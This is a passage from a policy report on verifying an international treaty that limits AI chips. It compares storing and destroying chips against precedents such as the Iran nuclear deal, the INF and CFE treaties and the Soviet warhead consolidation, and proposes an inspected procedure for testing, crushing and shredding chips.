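Hidden chips are a danger whether the declared chips are running, stored or destroyed, because their owner can still use them. Scher and colleagues stress that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. But destroying most of the declared chips makes hidden ones more valuable to a cheater, because the other side has fewer chips to respond with. Two countries could address this by destroying their chips in stages. They could start with half, when a 5 percent error in the count matters little, and use the inspections to improve the count before destroying more.

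Even a 90 percent cut carried out without cheating would not enforce a limit as low as MIRI's. If China networked its remaining 520,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a banned training run in about half an hour. Destroying a fixed share of chips slows the most advanced projects, but stopping smaller ones would also require monitoring.

Destroying surplus chips also wastes working equipment. The START treaties, which reduced American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear forces, are a partial precedent. But a surplus warhead has no economic use unless someone dilutes its uranium for reactor fuel, whereas even an old chip can do useful civilian work.

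### Iran's centrifuges and reactor

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used both storage and destruction, so the two can be compared within a single agreement. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The deal let it keep 6,104 installed and use only 5,060 of those to enrich uranium. Between October 2015 and January 2016, Iran moved the other 13,000 or so into storage at its Natanz plant, under continuous monitoring by the IAEA. Iran also shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. The American government estimated that these steps lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year.

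Iran treated its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak differently. As originally designed, the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. In January 2016 Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled its openings with concrete. The deal provided for a redesigned reactor that would make much less plutonium.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began breaking the deal's limits the following year. In November 2019 Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow, within days of announcing that it would. The deal had left 1,044 centrifuges installed at this underground site. That autumn Iran also reinstalled two groups of 164 advanced centrifuges that it had put in storage under the deal. The Arak reactor had still not operated when Israel bombed it in June 2025, more than nine years after concrete was poured into its core.

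The delay had other causes besides the concrete. Iran was rebuilding the reactor to the new design with foreign help, and it already had a faster route to a bomb through uranium. In January 2019 the head of Iran's nuclear program, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes like those it had filled with concrete. If so, Iran might have restored the old design sooner had it wanted to. For chips, the equivalent would be a hidden stockpile or an order already placed with a factory.

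Storing the centrifuges gave other governments warning, because inspectors saw Iran take them out, but no response stopped Iran. Most of Iran's later growth in enrichment capacity came from newer centrifuges it built afterward, each able to do several times the work of an old one.

### How stored chips age

Stored chips can also become obsolete, at a rate that depends on what chips the factories are making. Rahman estimated that hardware efficiency has recently improved 1.37-fold a year. At that rate, a three-year-old chip would do about 39 percent as much as a new chip of the same price. Rahman assumed that efficiency would improve only 6 percent a year under the MIRI agreement, which bans research into better chips. A three-year-old chip would then do 84 percent as much as a new one of the same price.

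The number of new chips matters even more. Two million H100s are about 4 percent of the present stock. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, they will be about 0.2 percent of it in three years, and hardly worth stealing for a state that has newer chips. But the newer chips would then be a much greater danger than the stored ones. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council limit yearly production to what is needed to replace aging chips and expand the stock modestly. If it did, the stored chips would remain about 4 percent of the stock and keep much of their value to a state planning a breakout.

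Better algorithms could even make stored chips more dangerous as they age. Rahman assumes that software would still improve 1.5-fold a year under the agreement. At that rate, after three years the same chips could do training that would have required 3.4 times as many chips at the start.

If monitoring the factories proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning the production of new AI chips. Letting existing chips run would then reduce the stock gradually, because most would wear out within about six years. Chips in sealed boxes would last longer and make up a growing share of the remaining stock, so a production ban would strengthen the case for destroying them.

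Waiting before destroying stored chips would save less money than ordinary depreciation suggests. By the earlier estimate, the world's stock would lose between 41 and 84 percent of its value in two years, but that assumes chips wear out and newer ones replace them as usual. With production capped, unused chips might keep their value. Governments could store surplus chips for a few years while verification improves, as long as the treaty set a date for destroying any that had not returned to permitted use. Without that date, the chips could still be in storage when a later government decided to leave the treaty.

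## How missiles and tanks were destroyed before inspectors

Governments that agreed to destroy surplus chips in front of foreign inspectors would have two large precedents. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), NATO countries and the former Soviet bloc disposed of about 50,000 tanks, guns, armored vehicles and aircraft.

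### From declaration to signed record

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, along with their launchers. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), each side listed the location, number and characteristics of its missiles as of November 1, 1987, five weeks before the signing, and supplied site diagrams and photographs. After the treaty took effect in June 1988, each side had to report every time it moved a missile or launcher.

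Inspectors had 60 days to check the lists. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history (Harahan, 2019), American teams could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and Soviet teams could visit 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Planners expected the American side of the work to require up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

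Each side then announced when it would destroy its missiles and took them to one of 12 sites named in the treaty documents. Just before the destruction, a foreign inspector confirmed their type and number. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes an early case in the Soviet Union. Both ends of the missile's canister were open, so the Americans could measure the missile and check that it was an SS-20, the three-warhead mobile missile that had prompted the negotiations. After the destruction, the leader of the inspection team and a representative of the owner confirmed the result in writing. Inspectors could return for a closeout inspection once a site no longer held missiles.

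The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) set out how to destroy each item. Crews burned or blew up rocket stages and crushed what was left. They cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise. They cut each launcher's lifting mechanism into two roughly equal pieces, away from the assembly joints, so that nobody could simply bolt the halves back together. The protocol required less destruction of Soviet trucks. Crews removed an SS-20 launch vehicle's missile equipment and supports and cut off at least 78 centimeters of frame behind the rear axle, leaving most of the truck in one piece.

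In the first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. It had to space the launches at least six hours apart and could collect no data except what it needed for range safety. Stages burned on the ground could not carry instruments. Without these rules, either side could have used the destruction to test its missiles.

The Soviet Union blew up its last SS-20 missiles on May 12, 1991, bringing the total destroyed to 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles. The United States sent 129 teams to watch the Soviet missiles being destroyed, about one for every 14 missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that hosts the inspection agency's histories online.

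### What the owners kept

Before a missile reached the destruction site, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear device and guidance parts. Crews crushed only the rest of the front section. When the United States destroyed its first two Pershing missiles in Texas in September 1988, it kept their warheads at an undisclosed location. Farenthold (1988), in *A Breakthrough in Arms Control?*, reported that the American government had asked for this exemption, citing a shortage of nuclear materials. The United States later rebuilt Pershing II warheads into bombs, while the Soviet warheads stayed in a stockpile that Russia eventually gathered on its own territory.

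Both sides had other reasons to accept the exemption. Inspectors could not have confirmed that a warhead was real without learning something about its design, which both governments kept secret. Each side also had many thousands of other warheads, so destroying these would have changed little. The treaty was meant to remove a class of missile, and a warhead without a missile could not threaten Europe in the same way.

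A similar rule for AI hardware that made owners crush their servers but let them keep the chips would achieve almost nothing, because the chip is the part that matters and the rest of the server is easy to replace. Even a broken chip may have parts worth salvaging.

### Watching the factory gates

The treaty also banned new production, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep making a permitted missile, the SS-25, at the Votkinsk plant, where it had assembled SS-20s. The two missiles had similar first stages and canisters, and left the plant in similar railcars. The clearest difference was that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-25's second stage was also 20 centimeters longer. American negotiators feared that the Soviet Union could ship SS-20s out of the plant inside SS-25 canisters.

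The solution was to station up to 30 American inspectors outside the plant around the clock for up to 13 years. They patrolled the perimeter and could measure, weigh and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look inside. They could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made Pershing II rocket motors until 1987. The United States was not making a similar missile there and offered the plant mainly to make the arrangement mutual.

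The American scanner, an X-ray machine called CargoScan, led to the most serious dispute at the gates. In March 1990, Soviet officials said they had not yet agreed it was ready for use. A railcar carrying a missile waited under constant American observation for eight days. After inspectors looked inside the missile's canister, Soviet officials took the railcar away without a scan. They also sent out two more railcars that inspectors had measured but not scanned. Secretary of State James Baker protested. Experts from both governments spent five days at Votkinsk working out new procedures, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. That was about 21 months after the first inspectors arrived.

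A chip treaty could monitor factory gates in much the same way, since very few factories make advanced chips. But inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile. Seventeen H100s are enough for a covered cluster and would fit in the trunk of a car, so inspectors at a chip plant would have to check every vehicle and probably every bag.

### Cutting up tanks

The CFE Treaty limited five kinds of equipment in Europe: tanks, other armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Most of the definitions relied on features that an inspector could see or measure. A battle tank, for example, weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 millimeters on a turret that turned full circle. Artillery had a caliber of at least 100 millimeters, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991).

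States with too much equipment had 40 months to get rid of the excess. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) gave four ways to destroy a tank:

- Cutting: crews severed the gun barrel within 100 millimeters of the breech, disabled the breech and one of the gun's pivots, and cut sections out of the hull, including the openings for the final drive.
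- Explosion: crews set off charges in the gun, hull and turret together, so that the hull and turret cracked and the gun came apart.
- Deformation: crews disabled the gun and squeezed the hull and turret until each was at least 20 percent narrower.
- Smashing: a wrecking ball fell on the tank until the hull had cracked in at least three places and the turret in at least one.

Most states cut their tanks with torches, while Poland smashed many of its own with an eight-ton ball. States avoided explosion and deformation because those methods cost more and worked less well, according to the Federation of American Scientists. States had to present the hull, turret and main gun for destruction but could keep other parts, such as the engine.

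States could also convert some vehicles into bulldozers, fire engines, cranes and other civilian machines. Each state could convert 5.7 percent of its declared maximum tank holdings, up to 750 tanks, though every state was allowed at least 150. Crews first had to take off the turret, disable the gun and remove part of the hull's top armor. Inspectors could watch this step with no quota on visits, and they could examine the finished machine.

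The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* reports that states had disposed of 50,170 items by November 1995: more than 19,200 tanks, 18,600 armored vehicles, 9,800 artillery pieces, 2,200 combat aircraft and 370 attack helicopters. The total includes items that states converted, reclassified or put in museums. Inspectors made more than 2,500 visits, and fewer than 50 led to disputes. Six former Soviet republics, including Russia and Ukraine, missed their quotas, but each alliance as a whole met its limits.

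The treaty did not cause all of these cuts. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that armies were shrinking anyway after the Cold War. Some reductions only moved equipment between countries. The United States gave 1,994 tanks to allies such as Turkey and Greece and destroyed only 639 old ones. Limits on each country's chips could similarly lead rich countries to pass on older hardware instead of destroying it.

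### The move beyond the Urals

The CFE Treaty limited weapons only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union moved 57,300 tanks, guns and armored vehicles east of the Urals. The table compares Soviet holdings in Europe with these transfers and with the equipment the Soviet Union later promised to destroy. The figures for holdings come from the Federation of American Scientists, and the others come from the Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991).

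| | In Europe, July 1988 | In Europe, November 1990 | Moved beyond the Urals | To be destroyed or converted there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 16,400 | 6,000 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 25,000 | 7,000 |
| Armored vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 15,900 | 1,500 |
| Total | 141,780 | 63,870 | 57,300 | 14,500 |

The move was legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty. The Senate committee thought the Soviet Union was partly carrying out withdrawals it had already promised and partly trying to avoid destroying its equipment. Either way, the final treaty required the destruction of about 23,000 Soviet items, while American officials had told the committee in 1990 to expect about 100,000.

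Other governments learned the full extent of the move on November 18, 1990, the day before the signing, when delegates exchanged data in Vienna. American officials first suspected that the Soviet figures left out 20,000 to 40,000 items, but the Soviet foreign minister had described the transfers in a letter that October, and by January American intelligence put the gap at only 2,000 to 3,000. The transfers also reduced the number of units and depots that inspectors could visit, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

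A dispute over a smaller group of weapons nearly caused the treaty to fail. The Soviet military had assigned 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces to its naval infantry and coastal defense forces, and argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. In December 1990 the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defense minister that the United States would accept this "over my dead body". In February 1991 Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

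In May, President Gorbachev sent his top general, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with a compromise. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) made it legally binding on June 14. The naval units kept their weapons and accepted challenge inspections. In return, the Soviet Union counted these weapons toward its limits and agreed to cut the same number elsewhere. On the same day, it made a weaker, political promise to destroy or convert 14,500 items beyond the Urals, about a quarter of what it had moved, by the end of 1995.

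Inspectors had no right to watch the destruction of equipment beyond the Urals. The Soviet Union promised only "sufficient visible evidence", which meant leaving the wrecks where satellites could photograph them. Russia inherited the promise and missed the deadline. A Russian general blamed the cost and argued that bad weather and neglect had already ruined the equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*. In 1996 the other states accepted a new deadline of 2000, and Russia agreed to display weathered tanks with their hatches and engine covers open and to let foreign experts examine them. Russia did not finish destroying the tanks until June 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*.

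A chip treaty would invite the same maneuver if it based a state's obligations on what the state held on the day of signing. During the negotiations, owners could ship chips to countries outside the agreement, and governments could move them to secret sites. Negotiators could instead use an earlier date and check each state's holdings against sales records, so the state would have to account for every chip that had left since then.

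The INF negotiators avoided this problem by making their ban worldwide. The Soviet Union wanted looser rules, or none, for missiles outside Europe, but the United States refused because the missiles were easy to move.

### How chips differ

| | INF missiles | CFE equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 9 tons for an SS-12 | At least 16.5 tonnes for most tanks | 130 kilograms for a server with eight H100s |
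| Number | 2,692 | 50,170 by November 1995 | 250,000 servers for every two million H100s |
| How to recognize one | Measurement, sometimes X-rays | Mostly by eye | A test with the power on |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Only after removing the gun and some armor | Needs no changes to the chip |
| Owner | Governments | Governments | Mostly companies |

At the average CFE pace of about 1,250 items a month, destroying 250,000 servers would take almost 17 years. A machine could crush chips much faster than crews can cut up tanks, so the slow part would be checking that every server is genuine. Anyone can see that a tank with a severed gun and a cut hull was a real tank and no longer works, but a pile of crushed electronics might have come from dummies.

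Chips are also harder than tanks to convert to civilian use. Removing a tank's turret leaves a vehicle that can still push earth but can't be used as a tank, so inspectors needed to examine a converted tank only once. A chip has no part that serves only the banned use, so inspectors would have to keep watching it.

Both treaties were much easier to carry out because governments owned the weapons. The armies that had to give them up took orders from the governments that had signed, and nobody lost income when a missile was destroyed. Even so, Belarus suspended its reductions for lack of money. The main private company involved was Hercules, which owned the Magna plant. Hercules lost no equipment and only had to admit inspectors to its gates, but preparing the plant still took nearly seven months of intense work, including security training for all employees, according to the Federation of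 American Scientists. A chip treaty would have to deal with thousands of private companies.

### How the treaties ended

Neither treaty is still in force. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on February 2, 2019, and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). In August 2025 Russia dropped its declared moratorium on deploying missiles the treaty had banned.

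Russia had complained since 1993 about the CFE Treaty's limits on its forces near its northern and southern borders. It suspended its participation in 2007, amid wider disputes over NATO's expansion and Russian troops in neighboring countries, and withdrew in 2023. NATO members then suspended the treaty. Simonet (2025) asks in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* whether the treaty could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine.

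These endings do not suggest that inspectors had missed hidden SS-20s or tanks that had not been properly destroyed. The disputed cruise missile was a new design from a different manufacturer, so guards at the Votkinsk gate would not have seen it. American intelligence found it, but the two governments could not agree on what to do about it. Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and the two disputes over INF missiles support this. In 1990 both governments wanted the treaty to work, and they settled the argument over the X-ray machine within a month, while five years of talks after 2014 failed to settle the cruise missile dispute.

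The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ended on May 31, 2001, after 13 years, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. For the treaty's last 18 years, each side could check the other only through its own intelligence. This was more acceptable for missiles than it would be for chips, because states have to test missiles in flight, where other countries can often track them. States don't have to test chips in the open, so the right to inspect chip factories should last as long as the limits do.

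## Destroying chips and proving that they cannot be restored

The INF and CFE protocols specified where to cut a launcher or a tank, but no tested protocol of that kind exists for AI chips. Scher and colleagues left the approved destruction methods to an unwritten annex, and Koopmanschap and Barten's list of policies from eight proposals includes no method of destruction. The closest models are the standards governments use for destroying computer storage, but these have a different purpose.

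### What has to be destroyed

An H100 is a small circuit board with one large package in the middle. Inside the package, the logic die does the arithmetic. The die is a single piece of silicon with 80 billion transistors, and TechPowerUp gives its area as just over 814 square millimeters. Next to it are stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each made of several memory chips. The die and the stacks sit on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon whose wiring connects them.

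| Part | Can someone reuse it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Logic die | Yes, on a new board, if the package is whole | Destroy |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes, with the package; with great difficulty by itself | Destroy |
| Interposer and package base | Only together with the die and memory | Destroy with the die |
| Circuit board | Yes, but a new one can also replace it | Recycle |
| Switch chips and network cards | Yes, as they are | Destroy, or register and keep |
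| Heat sinks, cases, power supplies | Yes | Reuse or recycle |

The memory matters because it is scarce. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers had obtained memory stacks attached with weak solder to cheap processors, so that they could remove the memory afterward. The stacks in an H100 are much harder to remove, but a cap on chip production would increase the incentive to try.

Switch chips and network cards cannot train a model, but they would help someone connect hidden chips into a cluster. The MIRI agreement counts networking equipment as AI hardware, but its rule on certified destruction covers only AI chips. The annex would have to specify what happens to the other hardware.

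### Why breaking the board is not enough

About a dozen Chinese companies repair H100s, A100s and other Nvidia AI chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Their technicians diagnose and repair faults in the circuit board and the memory, and replace broken parts. One company fixes up to 500 chips a month and has a test room that can hold 256 servers. It charges $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, which makes a damaged H100 well worth repairing.

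Other workshops replace the whole board. In Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules*, a technician removes the processor and twelve memory chips from an RTX 4090 gaming card and solders them onto a new $142 board. Adding twelve more memory chips, salvaged from defective cards, doubles the memory to 48 gigabytes, which makes the card much more useful for AI. Buying those twelve chips new would bring the cost of the upgrade to $430. Khan reports in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI* that Chinese companies now use machines to do the same with the newer RTX 5090.

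Moving an H100 would take more skill, because its package is larger and more delicate. But its memory is inside the package, so a workshop would have only one part to move. Cutting the connector, drilling through the board or smashing the power circuits would therefore leave the package, the valuable part, intact.

Slight damage to the die itself may not be enough either. Nvidia sells the H100 with 12 of its 144 processing cores switched off, partly so that it can use dies with small defects. A crack across the die would almost certainly ruin it, but breaking a small piece off one corner might not.

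Inspectors should not exempt old hardware. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes how to run a language model with 70 billion parameters on discarded processors that cost $60 each.

### Comparing the methods

The times and costs in the table are rough estimates for a single H100, excluding inspectors and preparation.

| Method | Time | Cost | Can someone undo it? | Hazards | What an inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
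| Firmware lock | Seconds | Almost nothing | Yes | None | An error message |
| Blown fuses | Seconds | Almost nothing, if built in | Probably not, but someone might bypass them | None | A failed test |
| Overvoltage | A minute | About $1 | Sometimes | Fire, fumes | A failed test, perhaps scorch marks |
| Crushing | Seconds | About $1 | No, if the die breaks | Sharp splinters | A broken die |
| Shredding to 2 mm | 0.6 to 6 minutes | A few dollars | No | Toxic dust, noise | Grains of similar size |
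| Melting | Hours per batch | A few dollars | No | Toxic fumes, heat | Metal and slag |

A firmware lock changes the low-level software that starts the chip. It is the weakest method because the maker could reverse it, and others might be able to as well. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* describes how modders can use tools stolen from Nvidia to load new firmware without failing the signature checks. Data-center chips are probably better protected than gaming cards, but inspectors could not rely on that protection to stop a state.

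Users can also work around a limit without removing it. Nvidia slowed some of the arithmetic on the CMP 170HX, a card it sold for cryptocurrency mining. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tested software that avoids the slowed instructions and found that it partly restored the card's performance on AI work.

A fuse on a chip is a microscopic link that an electric current can permanently break. If a chip had a master fuse, a technician could disable the chip in its rack within seconds. But inspectors would have to trust the maker's account of what the fuse controls, and a foreign maker could leave a way around the fuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions a secure enclosure that would destroy a chip if someone tampered with it. This could protect stored chips from theft, but inspectors would still have to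 examine the remains of any chip the enclosure destroyed.

Overvoltage is an unpredictable way to destroy a chip. The board receives about 48 volts and converts this to roughly one volt for the die. A surge at the input would probably burn out the converters first, and a repair shop can replace those. To be sure of destroying the die, technicians would have to bypass the converters, and even then the destroyed chip might look the same as a working one.

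Crushing gives inspectors the clearest view because they can watch the die break, but a memory stack at the edge of the package might survive. Shredding solves this problem. *Hard Drives vs. SSDs*, a page by SEM, which sells the equipment, explains that a disintegrator's rotating knives keep cutting until the pieces fit through a screen. A 2-millimeter screen would turn an H100's die into at least 200 fragments, none much bigger than a single core. Nobody could realistically rejoin them, since the broken wires are thousands of times thinner than a hair.

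Melting leaves the least behind if the temperature is high enough. A fire at 500°C would burn the plastic, melt the solder and probably ruin the die's wiring, but the die could come out in one piece. Although silicon melts at 1,414°C, a copper smelter running at about 1,200°C or more turns it into slag.

The best combination is probably to crush the exposed die in front of inspectors, shred the whole package, and later send the grains to a smelter. Inspectors can see a real die break in the first step, and the other two steps destroy whatever survives it.

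### Standards written for data

The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets some of the strictest rules for destroying storage devices. NSA (2020) requires disintegrators to cut devices into pieces no larger than 2 millimeters and to process at least 100 assorted devices in an hour. The machine may jam at most three times in that hour, and operators must be able to clear each jam within five minutes. The NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) also accepts burning above 500°C.

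For the two kinds of memory that lose their contents without power, however, the manual accepts unplugging the device for an hour. An H100 holds its working data in these kinds of memory, so unplugging it for an hour meets the standard for that memory, but the chip works as before when plugged in again.

The civilian guide, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), also aims to help organizations make stored data unrecoverable. The July 2025 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that bending a device, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may leave some data readable in a laboratory. It also advised against shredding or pulverizing devices that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because a small fragment of a modern drive can hold a lot.

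A fragment of a processor is useless for computing, so a 2-millimeter limit is probably stricter than a chip treaty needs. But the data standards are too lenient in another way, because they are designed for owners who want the device destroyed. A state might gain a great deal by shredding fake AI chips and keeping the real ones, while a bank has no reason to do this with its hard drives.

### From working chip to certificate

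A procedure for an eight-chip server could combine these methods with the identity checks used for storage:

1. Inspectors start the server on their own test bench and match each chip's signed reply to the register.
2. Each chip runs a known calculation at full speed, then fills its memory with test data and reads it back.
3. Technicians shut down the server and take out the chips and their heat sinks in full view. Inspectors photograph and weigh each bare chip.
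4. A press breaks the die and memory. The pieces go straight into a disintegrator that inspectors have emptied and searched for hidden compartments.
5. Inspectors weigh the residue and sieve a sample. Anything larger than 2 millimeters goes through again.
6. The owner and inspectors from both sides sign a certificate with the serial numbers, test results, times, weights and method. The technical body then removes the chips from the register.

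NIST's draft includes a sample certificate that negotiators could adapt. They would need to add an entry for the functional test, because the certificate is meant for erasing data, where that test matters little.

Weighing the residue is a weak check because the die makes up so little of the weight. An H100's die is about three-quarters of a millimeter thick and weighs about 1.5 grams. If the bare chip with its board weighs 500 grams, the die is 0.3 percent of that, and a cheater could replace it with a gram or two of any material. Chemical tests of the residue are also inconclusive, because the glass fiber in circuit boards contains silicon too. Weighing and sieving can show that the machine cut everything finely enough and that nobody removed large pieces. But only watching the chip from the test bench to the press shows that a working chip went in, so the bench and the press should be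 in the same room.

### Dummies and dead chips

Without the functional test, a state that had promised to destroy a million chips could hand in dummies or dead chips and keep a million working ones. It would have plenty of dead chips. Industry sources told BNN Bloomberg that an Nvidia processor generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If the average is four years, two million chips in constant use would produce about half a million faulty ones a year.

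If a deal requires destroying a fixed number or share of chips, only chips that pass the test should count toward the total. The pass mark could be somewhat below full speed, so that a chip with a minor fault still counts. Inspectors should also destroy the chips that fail, since someone might repair them, but record them separately.

Because the MIRI agreement counts broken chips as working ones, an owner can legitimately hand in a dead chip to remove its entry from the register. But a dead chip cannot prove its identity by signing a reply, so the owner could label it with the serial number of a working chip and secretly keep the working one.

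Inspectors could prevent this by relying on a tag glued to the chip during an earlier visit, when the chip still worked. They could also move the package to a working board, as the repair shops do, to see whether it responds. If neither is possible, the chip's entry should stay open until investigators find out what happened to the chip.

### A million chips in 100 days

Destroying a million chips in 100 days would mean 10,000 chips a day, or 1,250 eight-chip servers. The table lists the estimated requirements for ten sites operating 20 hours a day.

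| Resource | Assumption | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test benches | One hour per server | 63 |
| Disintegrators | 10 to 100 chips an hour | 5 to 50 |
| Technicians at work each day | Four hours of labor per server, eight-hour shifts | 625 |
| Inspectors | Eight posts at each site, five people per post | 400 |

The range for disintegrators is wide because the NSA's minimum of 100 items an hour includes small ones such as memory sticks. An H100 is bigger and tougher, and nobody has published a rate for it. Whatever the rate, ten sites would need at least ten machines, plus spares.

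Testing every chip, rather than a random sample of the servers, seems worth the extra time and equipment. Destruction is the last chance to check a chip, and 63 benches are not many.

The whole program would cost about $50 million, or $50 a chip, excluding transport and buildings. This assumes $200,000 a year for each inspector, $50 an hour for technicians and $100,000 for each disintegrator. By the earlier estimates, the owner would lose $13,000 to $16,000 for each H100-equivalent destroyed, so saving money on inspection would make little sense.

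A 90 percent cut in the American stock would be a much bigger job, removing about 33 million H100-equivalents. If each chip were as powerful as two H100s, that would be nearly 17 million chips, and the ten sites would need more than four and a half years to destroy them. Finishing in 100 days would take about 170 sites and 6,800 inspectors.

### Metals, dust and design secrets

Most of a server does not need to be destroyed. A million H100s come in 125,000 servers that weigh about 16,000 tonnes, but the bare chips with their boards might weigh only 500 tonnes. Recyclers could handle the rest as usual.

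This would save most of the metal. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) attributes nearly all of the metal depletion from making a card to its heat sink and circuit board. The processor and memory account for most of the carbon emissions from making the card, which recycling cannot undo. The MIRI agreement's salvage ban should distinguish between recovering metal from the residue and recovering parts that still work.

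*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that retired AI hardware contains gold, silver, palladium and copper, along with lead, cadmium and mercury. Shredding can release toxic dust and gases, so the NSA requires a sealed path to the waste bin and a fine filter on the exhaust air. The smelter needs its own emission controls because burning circuit boards can produce dioxins.

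Chip designers would also worry about their secrets. A 2-millimeter fragment can contain almost 400 million transistors, which a specialist could study under an electron microscope. This hardly matters for an H100, since a rival can buy a whole one, but it matters more for chips that a company or an army designed for its own use. To protect these secrets, the owner could remove any drives beforehand, inspectors could examine samples only on site, and everything could then go to the smelter under seal. The NSA's manual recommends destroying devices in bulk and mixing the debris, which would make a design harder to reconstruct.

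### What a trial would measure

Governments could try out the procedure before signing a treaty, using chips that data centers are already retiring. Nvidia's V100 from 2017 would be a good chip to start with because it is cheap, its die is about as large as the H100's, and it has stacked memory beside the die. Liquid-cooled racks would need a separate trial.

In the most important test, one team would try to get dummies, dead chips and relabeled chips past the inspectors, or swap chips between the bench and the press. If 300 varied attempts all failed, the inspectors could be 95 percent confident that such attempts succeed less than 1 percent of the time. A cleverer trick might still work, so the team should include people who know how smugglers and repair shops operate.

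Professional repairers should then try to revive chips after each method of destruction. Their success rate after overvoltage or crushing would show whether shredding is necessary, which nobody has established. The trial should also measure the time per chip, how often the machines jam, how much dust escapes, how closely the weights before and after destruction match, and how many working chips the test wrongly fails. Finally, a laboratory could try to recover design details from the residue, so that owners would know what it might reveal.

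## How Soviet nuclear weapons were gathered into Russia

Governments that keep surplus chips must agree on who will hold them. The largest precedent for gathering dangerous hardware in one country began in December 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in several new states. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia.

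### Who held the weapons and who could fire them

The Soviet Union left behind about 27,000 nuclear weapons, according to Harahan's *With Courage and Persistence* (2014), an official history of the American aid program. Tactical weapons, made for use on or near a battlefield, were apparently in all 15 republics, according to De Andreis and Calogero's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (1995). Only four republics had strategic weapons, which could reach the United States. Russia had about 7,300 strategic warheads by treaty counting rules, which undercount those on bombers. The table shows the other three republics.

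| | Missiles and bombers | Strategic warheads | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Last warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 176 missiles, 44 bombers | about 1,900 | December 1994 | May 31, 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 missiles, 40 bombers | about 1,360 | February 1994 | 1995 |
| Belarus | 81 missiles | 81 | mid-1993 | late 1996 |

Ukraine had more strategic warheads than Britain, France and China combined, but it could not fire them on its own. On December 25, 1991, the last Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, handed the launch codes to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. Five days later the new states agreed that Russia's president would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, with the consent of the leaders of the other three states that had them. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by a former American diplomat, describes a later arrangement under which missiles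 in Ukraine needed orders from both the Russian rocket forces and the Ukrainian president. On that account, Ukraine could block a launch from its territory but had no independent deterrent. American officials thought Ukraine might technically be able to gain sole control, though they considered Russia's warnings about this overstated.

Ukraine did have physical possession of the weapons. In 1992 the soldiers who ran the missile bases became part of the Ukrainian army. American officials assumed that Russians still guarded the bunkers that held spare warheads, and learned only in autumn 1993 that all the guards were Ukrainian. Russia was less worried, partly because its officers had served alongside the Ukrainians. It had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in the bunkers.

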